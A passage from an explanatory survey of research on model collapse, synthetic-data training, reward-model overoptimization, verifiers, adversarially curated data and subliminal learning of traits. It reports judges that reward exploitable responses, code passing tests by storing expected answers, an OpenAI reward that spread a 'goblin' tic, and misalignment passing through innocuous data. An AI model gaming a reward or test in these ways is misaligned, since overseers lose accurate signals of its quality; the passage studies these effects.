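*Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2023) found that without enough fresh real data in every generation, either quality or variety gets progressively worse. Training on a fixed set of real images plus synthetic ones, called the augmentation loop, didn't prevent this. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) summarises the result as showing that only the fresh data loop avoids degradation. The disputed curve in which an error doubled and then levelled off came from the augmentation loop.

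Image generators have settings that make pictures more realistic but less varied, and people usually publish pictures made with those settings. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the team called this "cherry-picking". Both quality and variety declined over the generations when sampling was unbiased. Biasing the sampling toward quality could keep the images good, but variety fell faster.

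Suppose the setting makes a normal curve generate samples with 10% less variance than the curve itself has. After ten rounds, about 35% of the variance is left, however many samples each round contains. Sampling error alone, with 100 samples a round, would have left 90%, and more data would have reduced that loss. Bias toward quality is therefore a more serious threat to a large developer than sampling error.

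In language models, the similar setting is temperature. A developer who generates training data at a low temperature reduces the amount of rare content in it even before a judge compares any responses.

### Replacing old data or keeping it

In the fully synthetic loops above, each generation's data replaced the previous generation's. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that data on the internet accumulate instead, and tested whether accumulation changes the outcome. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. After each generation they produced a new dataset of the same size, then trained a fresh model either on the new dataset alone or on all the data so far.

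Replacing the data raised the error on held-out stories at every model size and temperature tested, and raised it faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. By the eighth generation of replacement, the largest model was writing non-words such as "possibilitant" and "lovedk". Accumulating the data kept the error steady or lowered it. The original TinyStories protected the models even though they were themselves synthetic, written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because the held-out stories came from the same source.

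Accumulation also gives later models more data, which might explain the advantage. To check, the team replaced the old data with an equally large dataset made entirely by the latest model. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

Linear regression shows how the three policies differ. Suppose someone fits a linear rule with d features to T noisy examples, uses the fitted rule to generate new labels with fresh noise, and fits again. The first fit has an average error of σ²d/(T − d − 1), where σ² is the variance of the noise. If new data replace old, every generation adds the same amount again, so the error after n generations is n times the first. If data accumulate, the noise from generation i enters a pile that is i times larger, so its effect shrinks by a factor of i, and its contribution to the squared error by i². The total is

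1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the first error, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

| Generation | Replace | Replace with a growing synthetic set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.64 |

In this setting, accumulation makes synthetic data nearly harmless but not useful. At generation 100, only 1% of the accumulated data is real, and the error is still bounded. But the hundredth model's error is 63% higher than the first's, even though it has a hundred times as much data. If all that data had been real, the error would have fallen to roughly a hundredth of its starting value.

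A bounded average error also doesn't guarantee that rare content survives. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran the same comparison on models that generate human faces. Accumulating data slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and the later models kept major features such as gender but no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories.

Developers would need more and more computing power to keep training on all the data that accumulates. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) therefore added a third policy, in which real and synthetic data accumulate but each generation trains on a fixed-size subset. They compared it with replacement and full accumulation on normal curves, another simple statistical model and fine-tuned language models. Replacement led to collapse in every case, while full accumulation stayed stable. With fixed-size subsets, performance declined slowly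 but did not collapse. This policy is probably the most realistic of the three for developers who train on web data that is partly synthetic.

### What the 0.1% result means

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict these findings. According to its abstract, synthetic data can cause model collapse even when it makes up "as little as 1 per 1000" of the training set. The 2024 version of the abstract gave the figure as 1%.

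The claim rests on a formula for linear regression. When a share p of the n training examples is synthetic and there are many more examples than features, the error on real data is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c²

The first term is the ordinary error, which shrinks as the dataset grows. In the second, c² is the squared distance between the rule behind the synthetic data and the true rule. Mixing the two sources moves the fitted rule a fraction p of the way from the true rule to the synthetic one, which adds an error of p²c². This term doesn't depend on n, so adding more data of the same mixture can't remove it.

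Dohmatob and colleagues use "collapse" to mean that the error stops falling as training data is added. When 0.1% of the data is synthetic (p = 0.001), the error stops at c²/1,000,000, a millionth of the floor for a model trained only on the synthetic data. With 1,000 features and both σ² and c² equal to 1, the ordinary error falls to this floor only at a billion examples. It reaches the corresponding floor at ten million examples with 1% synthetic data and at 100,000 with 10%.

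The result assumes that the dataset grows without limit while the synthetic share stays fixed, and that the synthetic data stay equally wrong however large the dataset gets. The formula also describes only a single round of training. Dohmatob and colleagues define synthetic data as any data whose distribution differs from the test distribution, so the theorem would apply equally to human writing that differs in this way. The assumption that the synthetic data stay equally wrong is the most doubtful of these for a developer whose generator improves from one generation to the next.

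They also trained GPT-2 models on children's stories with synthetic shares ranging from zero to 100%, including 0.1%. Moderate amounts of synthetic data slowed the improvement from training on more text. They expected the slowdown to become a plateau eventually, so these experiments support the direction of the theory more than the 0.1% figure. In a survey of the field, *Context Collapse* (2026) repeats that 0.1% can halt progress but leaves out the size of the floor, which makes the claim sound much more alarming than the formula.

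The two regression results are compatible. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that the error has an upper bound, and Dohmatob and colleagues proved that it has a lower bound. An error that settles at 1.64 times its starting value is consistent with both, because it stops growing but doesn't shrink, even though a hundred times more data ought to have reduced it.

### The dispute over definitions

Schaeffer and colleagues sort their eight definitions of collapse into three families: rising error on real data, a distribution that loses its original shape, and a falling benefit from additional data. Under accumulation, the regression example counts as collapse by definitions that require only some increase in error or a changed relationship between data and accuracy, but not by those that require error to grow without limit or variety to vanish.

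Shumailov and colleagues define collapse both as the loss of a distribution's tails and as convergence to a distribution that hardly resembles the original. They also prove that when a normal curve is repeatedly refit to its own samples, its expected distance from the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth comes from random drift in the fitted mean, not from lost variance. The mean moves about a tenth of a standard deviation with each refit to 100 samples, and its expected squared distance from the starting point keeps growing.

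*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) proposes judging collapse by whether a single sequence of models ends up far from the truth with a probability approaching 1, because developers train one sequence and can't average over thousands. The refitted normal curve supports this choice because, with the corrected estimate, the variance averaged over runs never changes, even though every individual run collapses. However, *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) still describes the field as lacking a general definition of collapse.

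How soon collapse becomes a concern also depends on how it is defined. For a simple model in which each generation copies the proportions in a sample, Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that total collapse, when only one outcome is left, takes an expected time proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the original distribution. They conclude that, with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse.

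By the same calculation, rare content is much more likely to be lost. The risk depends on how many times a fact is expected to appear, regardless of the dataset's size. A fact that a model would write twice, on average, in a quadrillion tokens has the same 13.5% chance of being absent from the next batch as the soup has in a batch of 1,000.

Schaeffer and colleagues forecast that models will lose some rare content (tails and modes of the data), but that average error will not rise catastrophically or without limit. They add that nobody yet knows how many tails and modes will be lost or how quickly. The evidence above fits this forecast. Several members of the group also worked on the accumulation papers that the forecast relies on, and the forecast concerns pretraining on web data, where old data remain available.

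### How much human data is enough

If losing the original source causes the damage, a steady supply of human data should prevent it, and several groups have tried to work out how much a loop needs. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, treat a model as a list of probabilities θ over n possible outputs. Each round adds some of the model's own outputs to the accumulated data, along with μ human examples for every synthetic one. Over many rounds the probabilities approximately follow

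dθ/dt = τ(θ) − θ + μ(θ₀ − θ) + ε

Here θ₀ is the human distribution, τ(θ) is the distribution the model generates from after temperature is applied, and ε is training error.

At a temperature of 1, τ(θ) equals θ and the first two terms cancel. If there is also no training error, the only remaining term pulls the model toward the human distribution, so any supply of human data, however small, is eventually enough.

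Lower temperatures change this. Suppose humans use two ways of opening a story equally often, and the developer generates synthetic data at a temperature of 0.7. By the same equation, the even split is stable only if μ is at least 1/0.7 − 1, or about 0.43 human examples per synthetic one. With one human example for every ten synthetic ones, whichever opening gets slightly ahead grows to about 93% of the output. Developers who generate at temperatures below 1 therefore need a substantial share of human data to keep such a split stable, even if training is perfect.

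Marchi and colleagues' main theorem gives a ratio of human to synthetic examples that guarantees the model will stay near a stable point. They argue that earlier work understated the requirement by measuring error with straight-line distance, which can shrink toward zero as the number of outputs grows, even between two distributions with nothing in common. Under their own measure, which avoids this flaw, the guarantee requires more than 2/δ² human examples per synthetic one at a temperature of 1 with no training error, where δ is the probability of the rarest output. That is more than eight to one for a fair coin, and more than two million to one if the rarest output has a probability of 1 in 1,000.

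The equation shows that almost any amount of human data would be enough in both of these cases, so the theorem's ratio is sufficient but far from necessary. Models from developers with less human data won't necessarily collapse.

An intermediate step in the proof gives a more informative bound. In the long run, an output with human probability δ keeps a probability of at least about (μδ − η)/(1 + μ), where η is the largest training error on any output. With no training error and one human example for every ten synthetic ones (μ = 0.1), each output keeps at least an eleventh of its human probability, which matches the floor for mixtures of real and selected data. But the guarantee disappears once η reaches μδ. At that ratio, the training error would have to stay below one in ten million to protect an output with a probability of one in a million. Human data protects rare content only as far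 as the model can learn that content accurately, and large models probably can't do so for much of the rarest content in their training data.

### What carries over to selected data

Sampling error remains almost unchanged when a judge selects the training data. If a developer generates 4,000 recipes in groups of four, and a judge with no preference for or against soup keeps the best of each group, the soup is still missing from the 1,000 winners 13.5% of the time. The 3,000 rejected drafts don't reduce this risk because they never enter the training set.

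The loss of variety from quality-biased sampling applies most directly to training on best responses, because best-of-N selection is a stronger version of the same bias. The protection from original data applies just as directly, but only to models that keep training on that data.

Random drift only partly carries over to training on selected responses. Keeping the better half of samples from a normal distribution moves the mean 0.8 standard deviations in the direction the judge prefers, which outweighs a random error of about 0.1. A judge with outside knowledge can therefore prevent drift in the traits it scores. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) lists verifiers and fresh real data as ways researchers have prevented this kind of degradation. Nothing counters drift in traits the judge doesn't score. If a verifier checks only the final answer to a sum, for example,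 the vocabulary of the explanation would drift as if there were no selection.

The reassuring results about accumulation carry over least well to training on a model's best responses, because they depend on old data remaining in the training set. That assumption is fair for web pretraining but poor for many forms of post-training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for instance, trained on new batches from its latest version, which is closer to replacing old data than to accumulating it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left human filtering of outputs for future work, and Dohmatob and colleagues wrote in 2025 that rigorous study of how well filtering works was still lacking.

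Error on human text is also a questionable measure of success when developers deliberately select the training data. A developer who keeps only the best answers wants the model to move away from the average of what people write, and that movement would count as error in both regression results. Falahati and colleagues' single-judge chatbots had collapsed by some of the eight definitions because their perplexity rose, even though they had improved at what the judges were used to teach them.

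## When the judge of quality is wrong

The theorems on curated loops define quality as the judge's score. Under that definition, selection can reduce variety but can't make the average response worse. Real scores differ from true quality, so selection favors responses that the judge overrates.

### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose a reward model's score for a bear story is the story's true quality plus a random error that averages zero across all stories, and that quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1. Picking the highest score favors overrated stories as well as good ones, so the winner's error is positive on average. The winner among 16 stories scores about 2.5 above the mean on average, but only 1.25 of that is true quality, and the rest is error. A reward model without errors would pick a story whose quality is, on average, 1.77 above the mean.

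Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normally distributed quality and error:

expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

Under this rule a higher score always means higher expected quality. Harder selection delivers less than the scores promise, but it never does harm.

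Harm requires a different kind of error, such as a rare response that the judge badly overrates. Suppose the reward model scores responses exactly, except that one in 1,000 exploits a flaw and outscores every normal response, although its true quality is 3 standard deviations below the mean. Best-of-16 picks one of these responses 1.6% of the time, and the winners' average quality is 1.69 standard deviations above the mean. Best-of-100 picks one 9.5% of the time, and the average still rises, to 1.98. Best-of-1,000 picks one 63% of the time, and the average falls to −0.70, which is worse than choosing at random.

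Gao and colleagues expect most of the harm to come from responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. Selection then favors answers so long that extra length no longer improves them. The team had seen this in other experiments, where optimized models wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

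### How far selection can go

Measuring the effect required far more quality ratings than Gao and colleagues could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. The smaller models then selected responses, and the gold model scored the selected ones.

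For best-of-N selection, the gold score followed a simple curve:

true quality = d(a − b·d), where d = √KL and KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Here d measures how far selection has moved the outputs from the original model, a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how fast the judge's errors reduce that improvement. The slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so quality peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). At twice that distance, the gain is zero.

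For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2. This is a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 responses.

| N | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these constants, best-of-60,000 is barely better than best-of-4. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data with N up to 1,000, and it still predicted the gold score well when they tested it at 60,000.

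A developer who draws 10 to 30 responses once would stay well short of the peak in this example, but repeating the process can take the model past it. If the model copies its best responses exactly and the reward model stays fixed, a second round of best-of-16 chooses among 16 responses that have each already beaten 15 others, which amounts to best-of-256. Three rounds amount to best-of-4,096, and four to best-of-65,536. The total gain in true quality over the original model is 0.90 after the first round, 1.00 after the second, 0.88 after the third and 0.65 after the fourth. The reward model's scores rise every round, so a developer who watched only those scores would miss the decline.

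Developers can replace the judge during training. For RL, Gao and colleagues found a slightly different curve, d(a − b·ln d). They calculated that splitting the distance d into k equal stages, with a new reward model trained on fresh feedback at each, would add b·d·ln k to the final quality. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same from stage to stage, and it can hold only up to some number of stages. Fresh feedback doesn't reduce the effect of ordinary random error, because every new reward model has random errors of its own.

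Bigger reward models had a smaller b, and those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence, the usual safeguard, did not improve quality at a given distance from the starting model. It only made training stop sooner, though the team warned that this finding might depend on their settings.

### What later work added

Those experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation, so the fitted constants are now of historical interest. The general pattern has reappeared in newer methods, even in direct alignment algorithms, which train a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model to judge its answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that win rates, as judged by GPT-4, still followed the same curve as in RL. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the problem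 and may have made it worse.

The 2022 experiments left open how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence from the starting model. The two quantities set separate ceilings. Staying within K of the starting model limits the gain to σ√(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, however good the judge is. The other ceiling exists because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and, in this theory, carry no information about any others. The best of m draws from a normal curve lies only about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the mean, so extra comparisons raise the ceiling very slowly.

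They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and N up to 8,192. With error-free labels, the square root of ln M accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in peak quality. When a third of the labels were wrong, it still accounted for about 95%. A formula with plain ln M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, so the sharply diminishing returns are better established than the exact square-root form.

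If the formula holds, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. A loop that keeps moving away from its starting model while relying on a fixed set of comparisons will therefore soon reach the largest gain its judge can produce.

### How goblins got into ChatGPT

A mistaken judge has also affected a product used by the public. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how its models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors.

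OpenAI first noticed the pattern in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the word "goblin" a few times asked to include it in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

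Mentions of goblins rose further with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found most of them in responses that used the "Nerdy" personality. This was one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, and its instructions told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other ChatGPT responses.

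The instruction alone didn't explain why the habit grew from one model to the next, so the team examined the training rewards. They compared outputs from RL training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with these words higher. The reward was supposed to favor playful writing, but it overrated one easy way of sounding playful.

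The habit also appeared in responses without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only to responses with it. OpenAI tracked both kinds of response during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. This is probably because the same parameters produce both.

The habit could also spread through the reuse of RL outputs in later fine-tuning data. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. According to OpenAI, this created a feedback loop in which the reward made the tic more common, the tic entered the fine-tuning data, and fine-tuning made the model more likely to produce it again.

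OpenAI measured the rise in creature mentions, their concentration in Nerdy responses, the higher reward for responses containing them, the parallel rise without the Nerdy prompt, and the presence of creature words in the SFT data. It inferred the causal links between these facts. The evidence that the reward was at fault is strong, because the comparison held the task fixed. The evidence for the feedback loop is weaker. The SFT data could have passed the habit to the next model, but their contents don't show how much of it was passed on this way. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality and still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, which fits the loop. But its training had started before the team found the cause, so the faulty reward may have affected it directly.

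OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. These fixes came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool.

This was a drift in style, with no reported loss of accuracy, and OpenAI notes that it never appeared as a drop in test scores. The team could trace the habit because the word "goblin" is easy to search for. A slant in reasoning would be harder to find, and some traits pass through training data without any sign that a judge could detect.

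### How good a verifier must be

The usual remedy for these problems is to check the responses instead of scoring their appeal. Checking an answer can be much easier than producing a good one, so a verifier that couldn't do the task itself might still help a model improve. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) worked out how reliable such a verifier has to be.

In their theory, a model labels examples as one of two classes and is wrong a share p of the time. A verifier keeps each correctly labeled example with probability φ and each wrongly labeled one with probability ψ, and a new model trains on what is left. With unlimited data, the new model becomes perfectly accurate if p is below

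p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and perfectly wrong if p is above it. The formula describes a majority vote. The verifier keeps (1 − p)φ correct labels for every pψ wrong ones, and the correct labels are in the majority exactly when p is below p*.

| Verifier | Correct labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Lenient | 90% | 30% | 75% |
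| Strict | 30% | 3% | 91% |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Only the ratio of the two rates matters. The strict verifier discards most of the good data but can still handle more errors than the lenient one, provided that the developer can generate more data. With limited data, the switch is less abrupt. In simulations with a weak verifier, training on about 10,000 selected examples worked better than training on more.

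Feng and colleagues then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices. Its answer was within 1% of the correct values for 20.2% of matrices. When it generated 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of matrices. The candidate it assigned the highest probability was that accurate for only 19.2%, so choosing by the model's own probabilities usually missed the accurate answers it had generated.

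A new model trained on 10 million of these answers without verification did worse than the original, while a perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy. The break-even point was a p* of about 0.65, at which the verifier lets through just over half of the wrong answers. The theory predicted a break-even point of about 0.8, the original model's error rate. Near misses may explain the lower threshold, since two-thirds of the model's answers were within 2% of the truth and many "wrong" ones were still useful for training.

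A more capable model is not necessarily a better verifier. In a second experiment, Llama-2 wrote news summaries and various judges chose which ones to train on. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but its selections were no better than random ones. Selecting the summaries to which Llama-2 assigned the highest probability worked better, perhaps because those were easy to learn from. The best judge compared each summary with one written by a professional. Training on the 12.5% of summaries this judge scored highest beat training on the full set of human summaries. Feng and colleagues recommend estimating p* before training, since it predicted the ranking of the judges better than their writing ability did.

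### Where repeated verification leads

Feng and colleagues studied a single round, while *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* studies the same idea over many rounds. It uses linear regression and a verifier that accepts or rejects each example based on its own estimate of the true rule, which may be wrong.

A model trained on little data makes large random errors. Rejecting examples that conflict with the verifier's estimate removes some of this randomness, but it also pulls the model toward the verifier's mistakes. In the first rounds, the drop in random error can outweigh the effect of those mistakes. Later, little randomness is left to remove, but the model is still pulled toward the verifier's mistakes.

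Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11, and the model starts at 6. Each round halves the distance between the model and the verifier. The model moves to 8.5, 9.75, 10.4 and 10.7, and then approaches 11. Its error falls from 4 to 0.25 in two rounds, then rises toward 1. The loop has improved the model overall, but stopping after two rounds would have been better. A model that started at 9.5 would end up with twice its original error. If the verifier's estimate were 10, every round would help.

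The theorem behind this requires the number of verified examples to keep growing from round to round, so that sampling error dies out. Experiments with less tidy models behaved similarly:

- An image generator that had seen only 500 handwritten digits trained for 40 rounds on the top 10% of its own images of each digit. The verifier had learned from 60,000 real images. The generator's FID, where lower is better, ended at 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000. Verifiers that had seen fewer real images led to an early plateau or to deterioration.
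- A small language model retrained for 15 rounds on the 12.5% of its news summaries closest to human-written ones. Its test score rose at first and then levelled off. Without selection, the score hovered around its starting value.

In both cases the judge had information that the model lacked, from the other real images or from the human summaries. The gains are best understood as a slow transfer of that information to the model, which explains why they run out.

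### Proof checkers and matters of taste

A proof checker comes close to the ideal verifier. It tests every step of a formal proof against fixed rules, so ψ is essentially zero, and the model can fail 999 times out of 1,000 without spoiling the training data. Harder selection doesn't make the checker less reliable either. A reward model goes wrong on responses unlike those it was trained on, but a valid proof is valid however strange it looks. The checker can't establish whether the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant, and it doesn't test whether anyone can follow the argument.

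A software test suite is easier to exploit, because a program can pass every test by storing the expected answers. Training that rewards passing will favor such programs if the model ever produces them.

No fact settles which version of a bear story is correct, so ψ and φ have no clear meaning for it. The closest thing to a truth is what readers prefer, and readers disagree. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* concedes that natural language may have no single "true model" to converge to. New readers have to judge the stories a reward model scores highest to show how far they are from what people like. Selection can run for many more rounds with a proof checker than with a judge of taste before the judge needs correcting.

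### Careless and hostile judges

The judges discussed so far were wrong but consistent. When users select the responses, some click at random and a few may want to do damage. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, extended the selection update to the case where a share h of the choices follows a different reward from the rest.

Write w for e^r under the ordinary users' rewards and v for the same quantity under the others'. When each choice is among many outputs, the update gives

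new average of w = old average + (1 − h) · Var(w) / average of w + h · Cov(w, v) / average of v

The damage the minority does depends on the covariance between its tastes and the majority's. For people who click at random the covariance is zero, so if they make 20% of the choices, the model improves at 80% of the normal speed. A minority with different tastes still helps if the covariance is positive, and works against the majority only if it is negative.

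In the earlier case, half of a model's outputs have w = 1 and half have w = 2. If saboteurs with exactly the opposite preferences make 20% of the choices, the first round raises the average w by 0.10 instead of 0.17, and the worse outputs still eventually disappear. When they make more than a third of the choices, the worse outputs remain indefinitely.

Real loops may be more fragile. Wei and Zhang trained an image generator on CIFAR-10 with simulated users who preferred some classes to others, and reversed 20% of the recorded preferences. When the reversals were random, the generator still made a fair share of images from the favorite classes, though results varied widely between runs. When they chose the reversals to do the most damage, it made mostly images from the least popular classes. The individual images looked as good as before, so a check of image quality would not have revealed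 the problem.

Mixing in real images, which prevented most of the narrowing in Ferbach and colleagues' experiment, was a poor defense here. It pulled the generator back toward the original mix of classes, but not toward what the users wanted. Real data limits how far a bad judge can move a model, but it doesn't supply the preferences a good judge would have added. Wei and Zhang add that filtering out unusual choices could also remove minorities' honest preferences.

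### Models that learn from each other

A developer with a sound judge may still train on text or images from other companies' models, which other judges have shaped. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, analyze two models that each train on real data, their own outputs and the other's outputs, with people selecting some of the outputs. If the share of real data is large enough, both models stabilize, but more curation of one model can then leave it further from what its users want.

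For example, suppose curation makes a captioning model's captions one unit more vivid, as its users want, but also one unit shorter. An image model trains on the captions and makes plainer pictures when they are short. The captioning model then trains on those pictures, and each unit of lost length reduces its vividness by two units. The direct effect is +1 and the indirect effect is −2, so vividness falls by one unit overall, even though curation was right to select for it. Zhang and colleagues give a numerical example of the same reversal, but with their coefficients repeated training would diverge instead of settling, so their experiments are better evidence than the example.

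In one of these, two image generators were trained on CIFAR-10. The first generator's users preferred warm colors, and the second's preferred cool ones. Raising the curated share of the first generator's data from 50% to 60% brought its output closer to its users' preference as long as no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the other generator. Above that level, the same increase moved its output further away. When both generators took a large share of their synthetic data from each other, neither satisfied its users and extra curation had little effect.

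This happened because the two groups of users had opposite tastes, so heavier borrowing brought more of the wrong taste into the training data. A developer therefore can't judge the effect of curation by looking only at its own selection process. When the share of real data is above the required level, the theory limits the damage, so the change in alignment is at most proportional to the share of synthetic data.

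Borrowing from another model can also help. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.2 on science questions and another on school mathematics, then let them train on each other's unselected outputs for 15 generations. The table gives the prediction error of the billion-parameter versions, where lower is better.

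| Model and task | At the start | After 15 generations, half synthetic data | After 15 generations, all synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science model on science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Mathematics model on mathematics | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Science model on mathematics | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Mathematics model on science | 3.7 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Each model learned a good deal about the other's subject and lost almost nothing in its own when half of the data was real. The mathematics model became much worse at mathematics when all of the data was synthetic.

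The models also grew more alike. Vu and colleagues measured how similar their outputs were on a scale where 1 is the closest match in meaning. When half the data was synthetic, similarity on science questions rose from 0.73 to 0.88, while in a comparison without any exchange it fell slightly, to 0.70. Each model had become more capable, but a user who consulted both would have seen less variety in their answers.

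## Traits that pass through curated data unseen

A judge that correctly rated every answer it saw would avoid the errors described so far, but a model trained on the answers it chose might still pick up unwanted traits. In two lines of experiments published in 2025, models picked up such traits from answers that had nothing wrong with them. The answers were lists of numbers in one and honest solutions to programming problems in the other.

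### Owls in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported the first effect in *Subliminal Learning*. They told a teacher model in its system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) that it loved owls and thought about them all the time, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. A filter discarded every completion that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, which removed 23% to 38% of the data, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026).

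The student was a fresh copy of the same starting model, without the system prompt. After fine-tuning on 10,000 of the surviving completions, it developed a preference for owls. A control student trained the same way on numbers from an unprompted copy did not, so training on numbers alone didn't cause the change. The team also found that computer code and written reasoning could carry traits, including misalignment, a broad tendency toward harmful behavior.

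Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and extended it to preferences for people. When the teacher's prompt favored Donald Trump, a student based on the Qwen2.5-7B model named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. They also trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a teacher that favored pandas from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5.

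Xie and Hu distinguish subliminal learning from model collapse because a student model can pick up a trait this way without becoming less accurate or less varied, and the trait may be harmless.

### Why the starting model matters

In the number experiments, the trait mostly failed to pass when the teacher and student were built from different starting models. A theorem by Cloud and colleagues helps explain why. If the teacher and student start from the same parameters, a small enough step of imitation, on any data, can't make the student worse by the measure used to train the teacher.

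A toy model with two parameters, a and b, shows how this works. Suppose a sets the preference for owls, and the model's numerical output is 2a + b. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises a by 0.1, which raises the teacher's output by 0.2. The student then trains to match the new output. Gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the output, so with a step size of 0.1, a rises by 0.04 and b by 0.02. The student now prefers owls more, although its data contained only numbers. If the student came from a different model with output −2a + b, the same training would lower a by 0.04.

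The general argument has the same form. Let v be the change in the teacher's parameters and J the matrix of how much each output changes with each parameter. The teacher's outputs shift by about Jv, and a student trained on squared error takes a step proportional to JᵀJv. The dot product of that step with v is proportional to |Jv|², which is never negative.

The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size. It also assumes that the teacher's parameters have changed, and a system prompt doesn't change them. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations, and that fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar vector. Undoing the student's shift along that direction removed more than half of the trait. For four of the 16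 animals they tested, adding the teacher's vector to the model didn't make it prefer that animal, and the student didn't acquire the preference from the numbers either.

### How general the effect is

Subliminal learning varies widely between models and traits. Van der Weijden and colleagues found a strong effect in Qwen, a weaker one in Google's Gemma and almost none in Mistral's Ministral. Some animals became less popular with a model after it trained on numbers from a teacher that favored them. Chess moves also carried preferences, though less strongly than numbers. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) found clear transfer from prompted teachers in only one of four models, and the more complex belief that AI is superior to humans didn't transfer. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the effect in models that process images as well as text.

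Most of the experiments on open models used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains a small add-on whose size depends on a setting called rank. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also mostly disappeared when they tested the model with a different system prompt from the one used in training.

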